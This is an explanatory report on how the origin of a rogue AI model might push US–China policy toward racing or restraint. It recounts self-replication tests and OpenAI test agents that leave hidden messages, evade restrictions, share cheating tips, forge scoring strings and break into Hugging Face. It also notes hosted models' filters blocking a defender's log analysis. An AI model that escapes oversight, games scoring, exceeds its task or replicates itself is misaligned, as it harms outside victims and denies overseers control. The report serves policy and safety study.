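# How the origin of a rogue AI model could push the United States and China towards racing or restraint

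## Rogue agents and the three possible origins of their model

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps outside the control or authorization of the people responsible for it. An outbreak occurs when such agents copy themselves, or spread across computers that their developer does not control. Every agent runs on a model, the trained network that produces its decisions. A model's origin is the country of the developer that trained it. The strongest models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, and the two governments already treat AI as a contest. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Officials facing an outbreak would therefore ask early which country the model came from.

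There are two predictions about how the United States and China would react to learning a rogue model's origin. The first is that blaming a rival's model for a safety failure would give each government a reason to race, so each would speed up AI development, or refuse to slow it, to stay ahead. The second is that both governments would see that the same failure could hit them whoever built the model. This shared exposure would make restraint possible, meaning limits on training, release or deployment that each accepts if the other does. Neither prediction has really been tested, because as of late 2026 nobody has documented a self-sustaining outbreak of rogue agents.

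AI agents have escaped from tests several times. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that the first two had occurred, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. His running example was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In November, Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reported that Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model had each got into the systems of three outside organisations that year through misconfigured test environments.

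A case on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, involved rogue agents and came close to being an outbreak, but was not one. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters exclusive, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, trading advice on how to cheat at their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order in June, agents made backup pages, including one with a name starting in ZZZ so that it would be deleted last. The agents copied text, not the model itself. Public server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, so the model was apparently still running where OpenAI could switch it off.

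### Three origins

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can cut off their access. Most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are closed and American, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, the parameters that determine its output. American examples include Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi.

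*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when releasing weights does more good than harm. Commey writes that a provider hosting a model can monitor its use, terminate that use and withdraw the model, but cannot recall a model once its weights are openly released. Open models are also harder to track because users can run them on any adequate hardware, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central data source therefore shows everywhere they are.

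According to Tribune Online, no rule clearly assigns fault when an agent causes damage, and the model's developer, the infrastructure provider, the company that deployed the agent and the end user could each be liable. A voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No court has yet ruled on an outbreak, so the remarks on courts in the table below are inferred from where the companies are based.

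| Origin | Who can shut the model off | Who holds the logs | Recall of copies | Who is legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American frontier model | The developer and its licensed hosts | The developer and its hosts | Not needed, unless someone steals the weights | Unsettled, but the developer is a known company within reach of American courts |
| American open-weight model | Each operator, for its own copies only | Each operator, if it keeps any | Impossible | Unsettled; the operator may be unknown, the developer is within reach of American courts |
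| Chinese open-weight model | Each operator, for its own copies only | Each operator, if it keeps any | Impossible | Unsettled; the operator may be unknown, the developer answers mainly to Chinese authorities |

The two open-weight rows differ only in the last column. Neither Alibaba nor Meta could recall its open-weight models (Qwen and Llama), so the nationality of such a model matters very little for ending an outbreak. It matters politically because of what governments infer from it.

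Some Chinese models are also closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers. If a rogue agent ran on a model like this, a Chinese firm would be able to cut off its access and would hold the logs of its use.

### What a government might read into the origin

A government that learns the model's origin may believe it has also learned who is at fault, whether somebody released the agents on purpose, who can stop them, and who is ahead in AI. Origin is much better evidence for some of these conclusions than for others.

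Fault is fairly easy to assign with a closed model because the developer trained it, runs it and has the records. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was also the operator, the party that started the agents. With open weights, the operator may have no connection to the developer and may have altered the model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new modified models on Hugging Face in September 2025. A "Chinese model" found in an outbreak could well have been retrained recently by someone in the United States.

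If rogue agents run on a closed American model, Washington can ask the company behind it to stop them, and Beijing can complain to Washington. With an open-weight model, neither government has anyone to turn to. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that "there is no single off switch" once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins replicating. If American officials demanded that China shut down rogue Qwen agents, Alibaba would be unable to do it, and the officials might easily mistake that for a refusal.

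An outbreak would also be an unplanned demonstration of what a model can do, and people treat such demonstrations as evidence of who is ahead. When DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese startup, released its R1 model in January 2025, the shock caused the American chip company Nvidia to suffer the largest single-day loss in US stock market history, even though R1 was not the best model for every purpose. People would probably interpret damage by a rival's model the same way, and with more fear, even though it would be a poor measure of who leads. To spread, a model needs access to its own weights as well as skill, so the first outbreak could come from a country whose models trail the frontier.

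A rogue model's origin is least useful for determining intent. Air and colleagues distinguish deliberate release by people from replication that an agent begins on its own. They think both state-aligned groups and criminals have motives for deliberate release. The same model could be involved in either case, so knowing which country it was made in does not show which one occurred. Officials may still speculate before the evidence is in. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected "SI", or superintelligence. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity as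 the explanations. Nobody involved reported any evidence of malicious AI.

### Which models can copy themselves

The best-known early experiment tested one open-weight model from each country. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai told the two models to start a second running copy of themselves on the same machine, then left them alone. The task did not require breaking into anything. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 9 of 10. Neither model ever refused, and in three of its trials Llama did not work out how to copy itself. Ten trials per model are too few to rank the two. If they were equally able, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's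 exact test).

The team chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent that runs on a closed model still sends its requests to the developer's server. If OpenAI, for example, shut down that server, both the original and the copy would stop. A follow-up from the same university, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

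*RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, sets a harder standard. It defines autonomous replication as a system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet, which is close to the meaning of an outbreak. Its tests break that ability into parts: getting money and computing power, taking the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere, and staying there. In 2025 *RepliBench* found that five frontier models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the parts. UK AISI points out that passing every part would not prove that a model could replicate autonomously.

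UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the RepliBench tests, and that two frontier models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute thought success in real conditions was unlikely and had seen no model attempt replication spontaneously, but the report predates the incidents of 2026. It does not name the models or companies, so readers cannot separate its results by country.

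Air and colleagues did name their models, in tests from May 2026 that required an agent to break into a second machine and leave a working copy of itself there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, and Alibaba's small Qwen3.6-27B also in 33%. Claude Opus 4, a year-old closed model, succeeded in 6%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 falls to 15% (12 of 82 runs) and Qwen3.6-27B only to 27% (16 of 59). An operator who has a model's weights can train refusals away. The comparison included no American open-weight model. The targets were easy, each with a single flaw and no defences, and the agents knew where to find them. Outside the tests, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, which the team considers the main obstacle.

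The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the experimenters had them install a Qwen model instead of copies of themselves.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, Epoch had estimated a gap of around three months.

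Cyber skill is the more relevant measure, since an outbreak requires breaking into machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from narrow tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI warns against extending these results to other capabilities, so they do not directly measure self-replication.

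It is not clear that the gap is still closing. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. As of 16 October 2026, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months behind, according to *Open-weight models*. All of these leading open models are Chinese. The American open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's general index in May 2026, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

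To survive its developer's intervention, an outbreak needs an agent that can break into other machines and a copy of the model's weights to run there. Closed American models acquire the skill about half a year before Chinese open-weight models, but their agents would have to steal the weights from the developer and then find hardware large enough to run them. Anyone can already download the weights of the Chinese models. American open-weight models can also be downloaded, but they are less capable than the Chinese ones.

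On this evidence, the first rogue agents to do serious damage would most likely run on a closed American model. The first self-sustaining outbreak would more likely run on a Chinese open-weight model, some months after the leading American models had reached the same skill. This is a guess based on ability alone, and it doesn't account for whether any agent would try or whether a person would launch one deliberately. The two origins could also combine, as they did in the May 2026 tests, where an American model broke into a machine and left a Chinese model running on it. Investigators would then find Qwen on every infected server, while the best evidence of the American model's role would be in its developer's logs.

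## An American frontier model: the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. The agents ran on closed American models, so the US government had no foreign culprit to blame. There were also no known Chinese victims on whose behalf the Chinese government could complain.

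### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to two months earlier, during certain training runs in which OpenAI had intended agents to work alone and offline. On 12 May one agent left a note for the others in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages, and on 26 May another used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But the managers who handled an outage of the service on 5 July did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and they had the service rebuilt and let cybersecurity tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

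The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected passwords to other internal systems. An internal research model did most of this, and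 GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, played a smaller part.

OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and worked out within hours how to forge the hidden string, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to join.

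No person ordered the attack. The evidence for this is not perfect, but it is unusually good because OpenAI had recorded the agents' reasoning and let outsiders read it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact private information. The reviewers relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to do much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of who inside the company knew what, and when, is OpenAI's own.

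The models were running in OpenAI's tests while their commands ran on Hugging Face's machines. Activity on the message board declined after many of the test runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI began stopping the rest on 19 July. The models depended on OpenAI's servers, so this was not a self-sustaining outbreak.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack and that it did not know which model the agents used. It might have been a closed model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model with none. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

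Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity in its own network. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on the 21st. Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack from its log of more than 17,000 events. The answer came from OpenAI's records. If the agents had run on a downloaded model, no developer would have had records to check, and the uncertainty could have lasted much longer than five days.

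After the admission, attention shifted to OpenAI's conduct. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details about how the attack happened. OpenAI promised a technical report, and by 29 July it was working with METR and Redwood. The pressure was easy to direct because OpenAI was a known company with an office, a board and logs.

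### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with frontier models that run on their developers' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. By its estimate, the analysis took hours instead of days, and the passwords in the log never left the company.

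David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, treated the breach as a matter of American competitiveness before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 20 July that he saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He wrote that Americans were only making themselves less competitive. China came into the argument because a Chinese model had helped Hugging Face, while the origin of the attacking model was still unknown.

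Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It wrote that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI's admission the next day also made Sacks's point harder to generalise, because the attacking models had been running with reduced refusals. Filters that obstruct defenders are a real problem, but this attack came from models with too few restrictions. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

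Two days after the admission, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), which argued that Washington should stop judging models good or bad by country. A ban on Chinese models, which some in Washington wanted, would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and undercut American companies, but objects that officials might not discover the drawbacks of a ban until an attack was under way.

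In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren reached a similar conclusion about bans but was much more worried about open weights. He wrote that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cybersecurity. He also expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of an attack like this one and that someone would strip out their safeguards. An attacker would benefit just as much as Hugging Face did from a model that nobody else can restrict.

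Hugging Face needed a strong model that it could run itself and that would not refuse its requests. In July 2026 the best such models were Chinese. An equally strong American open-weight model would also have worked, and a closed model with special access for defenders might have met most of the need. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the attack. The episode is therefore a good argument against banning Chinese models before a substitute exists, but a weaker argument for depending on them permanently.

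Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticised Washington and Beijing for spending the week arguing about who should have which models, when the important news was what a model had done. The rogue model had run on American chips in an American data centre for an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. New American review periods for AI models would not have helped either, because they were voluntary and the breach happened inside a private research environment before any review would have begun.

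### What slowed down, and why

OpenAI's first pause had the clearest link to the breach. Immediately after the attack, the company locked away the model that had driven it and stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

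OpenAI attributed the August measures both to the breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that Astra had nothing to do with the breach. The evidence about Astra's capability would have given OpenAI grounds to slow the model down even without the breach. The breach almost entirely explains the emergency stop in July but only partly explains the August pause. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, a step that the Associated Press connected with agents probing US government websites over the summer.

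Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that OpenAI's disclosure of the breach had prompted it to investigate its own tests. The investigation found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, which Anthropic reported on 30 July. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

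The pauses were responses to Anthropic's own incidents, but without OpenAI's admission Anthropic might have found those incidents later or not at all. In April, before anyone had heard of the breach, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty environments were rewarding models for cheating. But in February it had weakened its formal promise to pause. Neither company's behaviour in 2026 fits the simple account that only safety-minded developers slow down.

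On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not call for an immediate pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

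The letter's wording suggests that concern about automated AI research prompted it, although the timing suggests the breach did. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's opening, which is about companies that believe they may be close to automating AI research. Anthropic had raised the same worry on 4 June, when it became the first leading developer to call for a coordinated way to pause. The breach probably brought the letter more signatures and attention, though no signatory's private reasons are on record.

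Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is better evidence of a change of mind because he had been a leading advocate of moving quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he called the breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and later said AI development might need pacing to give society time to adapt. He had also discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter.

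Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. The essay came after both companies' incidents, but Amodei also wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their own successors. Anthropic had been making that case since June, so the breach may have strengthened his argument but did not start it.

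Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in early September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that this investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it was not a direct result of the breach.

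Washington had been willing to restrict American models even earlier. In June, Forlini writes, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around one model's cyber safeguards. It also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The government evidently did not need an escape to become cautious about a particular product.

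### How China responded

Xi Jinping made Beijing's best-known statement on AI safety that month in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July. It cannot have been a reply to OpenAI's admission, because nobody outside OpenAI knew that its models were responsible until four days later. Chatham House reports that Xi called for AI systems to remain under human control. He also promoted a new Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests first. The speech shows that China was already calling for control over AI while competing with the United States for influence.

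Chinese critics often describe American safety warnings as commercially motivated fearmongering. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai made a careful version of this charge about Anthropic's June proposal for a pause mechanism. It described the proposal as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position, and pointed to the company's work in defence and cybersecurity. This analysis came before OpenAI's admission, so it is evidence of existing attitudes in China, not of a reaction to the news. The suspicion was not only Chinese. Chatham House mentions a handful of cynics, without specifying their country, who accused OpenAI of crying wolf to make its technology seem powerful.

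It is easier to claim that a proposal is commercially motivated than that a break-in is. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was responsible, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI's account. OpenAI's admission exposed the company to a Senate inquiry and questions about liability, though it might still have exaggerated what the episode shows about its models' power.

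Eric Xu of the Chinese technology company Huawei took another view, saying that Chinese developers may need to speed up to feel the risks. His remark implies that the dangers may be real for whoever is at the front. It also reverses the prediction about shared exposure, because if developers take a danger seriously only once their own models can cause it, China would have to race before it had a reason for restraint.

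Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skill by only about half a year, and OpenAI warned in August that other developers' models would soon be able to do what its own had done. Chinese officials who accepted those estimates could expect a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory during 2027, and could prepare for it without trusting OpenAI's motives.

China's main official guidance on such risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is now in version 3.0. The first two versions appeared in September 2024 and September 2025, so a third was likely in 2026 even without the breach, and its release alone is weak evidence that the breach changed Chinese policy. Uren mentioned reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models. He thought the Chinese government would not long tolerate the release of ever more powerful models with removable safeguards,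 and he used the breach to show what such models could do. The link between the breach and the possible restrictions is his inference, and China would have reason enough to restrict exports just to protect its technology from foreign rivals.

### China as the reason not to slow down

The main American argument against a slowdown predated the breach. By mid-May 2026, Anthropic had published an essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries will shape the rules for everyone. It urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei repeated the concern in late July, warning about authoritarian governments building "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Around that time, his company was discovering that its models had broken into other organisations.

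A developer can want everyone to slow down together and still fear slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* said that no single company could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios reported that companies and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China. The breach showed that American developers could lose control of their agents, which is a reason to want a slowdown, but it did not ease the fear of slowing down alone because it gave no information about whether Chinese developers would join.

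Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He was responding to weeks of such calls, so the breach is at most a distant cause of his remarks. On 29 September he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. It set no limit on how fast the companies could develop AI.

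American companies paused particular kinds of training or testing for weeks at a time, and resumed when they themselves were satisfied. The federal government investigated, and in June it had restricted individual models, but it did not slow the industry as a whole. A developer can pause for two weeks without resolving how to handle competition from China, but a year-long slowdown would make that necessary. Those who called for the means to carry out such a slowdown wanted an international effort.

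Because the model was American, senators, executives and reporters blamed OpenAI, and nobody needed to ask whether a foreign government had released the agents. The model's origin also seems to have made the breach easier to treat as a safety problem, since OpenAI's confession ruled out blaming China for the attack. But the effect was limited, and by 24 July, three days after the confession, American officials were threatening sanctions against a Chinese developer, Moonshot, for allegedly copying American models.

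That dispute makes it hard to isolate the effect of the breach. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model the same week Hugging Face reported the attack, and news of a strong Chinese competitor would have pushed Washington towards racing in any case. The harm was also small. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. If an American model shut down hospitals, there might be much stronger demands for a halt or for American AI to defend hospitals.

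## American tools anyone can copy: WannaCry, Llama and gpt-oss

An American-made tool has already helped disrupt hospitals. On 12 May 2017 a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows machines and displaying a demand for $300 to $600 in bitcoin. It broke into the machines using EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had put the stolen code online a month earlier.

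WannaCry is the nearest precedent for an outbreak of a rogue AI running on an American open-weight model. The NSA developed a powerful exploit, EternalBlue, which became public, and somebody else used it in WannaCry to cause damage that the NSA could not stop. However, the NSA meant to keep EternalBlue secret, while companies publish open weights on purpose. WannaCry also followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent could change its methods when one failed.

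### How WannaCry spread

The WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of the cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. It affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals in England, and some services had to turn away non-critical emergencies. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

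Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours. He noticed that the worm first tried to contact a particular web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Luckily, nobody owned the address, so he registered it. Versions without this check appeared within days. In August 2018, fifteen months after the outbreak and despite an available fix, a variant infected 10,000 machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and forced it to close several factories temporarily.

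China was among the countries hit hardest, while the United States largely escaped. *Ransomware hits 'hundreds of thousands' of China PCs* (2017) reports that Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, counted 29,372 infected institutions, including government offices, universities and hospitals. China's national emergency response centre confirmed that half of the infected internet addresses were in China by 14 May, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017). The network that connects Chinese universities disputed Qihoo's account, saying that only 66 of 1,600 universities were affected, mainly because they had not updated their systems. The true scale in China is therefore uncertain.

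### Who took the blame

The first response came from Microsoft. Two days into the attack, its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that governments were causing widespread damage by stockpiling software flaws and then failing to keep them secret. He compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He also blamed the failure to update computers, and called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers. Microsoft had an interest in this argument because the flaw was in its own product.

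*Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, drew the opposite lesson from the missile comparison. If someone steals a missile, the military should guard its missiles better, but nobody would expect it to give them up. The article found no evidence that the NSA was hoarding hundreds of flaws it did not use. It blamed the agency's poor security, the criminals, and hospital administrators who had neglected their systems, but credited the NSA with getting information to Microsoft in time for a fix.

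The state-run China Daily's editorial of 17 May, *Greater global cooperation required to fight cyber crime* (2017), put some of the blame on the NSA. It noted that there were no clues yet about who had launched the attack, and it accused Washington of hypocrisy for complaining about Chinese espionage while running vast surveillance programmes. By then Western media were already naming North Korea as the chief suspect. The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks* (2017) summarised a New York Times explanation for China's reluctance to do the same: North Korea was officially China's ally, and it reached the internet mainly through the Chinese company China Unicom. Blaming the NSA for making the tool let Beijing avoid the embarrassing question of whether North Korea had used it.

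The editorial concluded from the attack that China should work more urgently on its own core technologies, and that China and the United States should hold more meaningful talks on cybersecurity. The first is close to a call to race and the second to a call for restraint, so a government that blames its rival's tool does not have to choose between them.

Li (2017), in *WannaCry Calls for Closer China-US Cyber Cooperation*, made the fullest case for restraint. Li, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CICIR, argued that no country could protect itself alone from an attack that spread to every internet user it could reach. He compared cyberweapons to makeshift firearms, which are easy to lose and easy for criminals to rebuild. He proposed that the two countries share information about threats and begin work on arms control in cyberspace, though he also blamed the United States for militarising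 the internet. People now make almost the same shared-exposure argument about AI. However, Li was a single researcher, and his article did not commit the Chinese government to any of his proposals.

Seven months after the attack, Washington publicly blamed its operator. On 19 December 2017, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, told a White House briefing that North Korea was responsible. Investigators had matched the attack to tools, habits and infrastructure that North Korean hackers had used before. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the analysis and agreed. Bossert said the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. When a reporter asked what consequences North Korea would face, he answered that the United States had little room left to apply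 pressure.

One act of restraint followed on 15 November 2017, when the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, by which the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Inside Privacy attributed the publication to criticism of the government for withholding flaws that attackers later exploited. The Obama administration had already established the process, according to New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), but the public now learned which agencies took part and what they had to weigh.

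The charter left the NSA running the secretariat and let agencies keep some flaws secret. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reported that Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" and withheld others. In a White House statement, he said he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found. Washington had accepted more openness about its own decisions without asking anything of China in return, and the two governments did not go on to agree limits on such tools. There is also little sign that WannaCry pushed them towards racing, since Xi Jinping had been urging China to develop its own core technologies before it appeared.

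### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta gave Llama away, so nobody had to steal it. In early November 2024, reports emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on a version of the model. Researchers can build a tool without any military unit using it, so The Diplomat may have overstated the case when it described the People's Liberation Army as having begun "deploying" it.

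Meta replied that such use violated its terms. The Diplomat called this reply impotent, because Meta could never enforce its terms on the Chinese army. Meta also had no accounts to close, whereas Anthropic could close accounts when state-backed hackers used its closed Claude models for espionage in 2025.

Days later, Meta opened Llama to American government agencies and contractors working on national security. This looks like a racing response, since Meta extended military use at home after learning of a rival's military use of its model, and did not announce tighter limits on its next release. But such arrangements usually take longer than a few days, so Meta had probably planned the change already. The reports may have affected the timing or the way Meta presented it. Opening an existing model to new users is also different from building the next one faster.

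The episode is weak evidence about outbreaks. Nobody had lost control of an agent and there were no victims, so the story embarrassed Meta over competition with China but did not involve a safety failure. It does show how quickly the case for withholding a model from a rival can weaken. The Diplomat took the army's use of Llama as a sign that China considered its own models far behind. By the end of the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced R1-Lite, which solved 52.5 per cent of a set of advanced mathematics problems, against 44.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Two years later the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and Chinese military laboratories had much less reason to want an American one.

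### PromptLock and gpt-oss-20b

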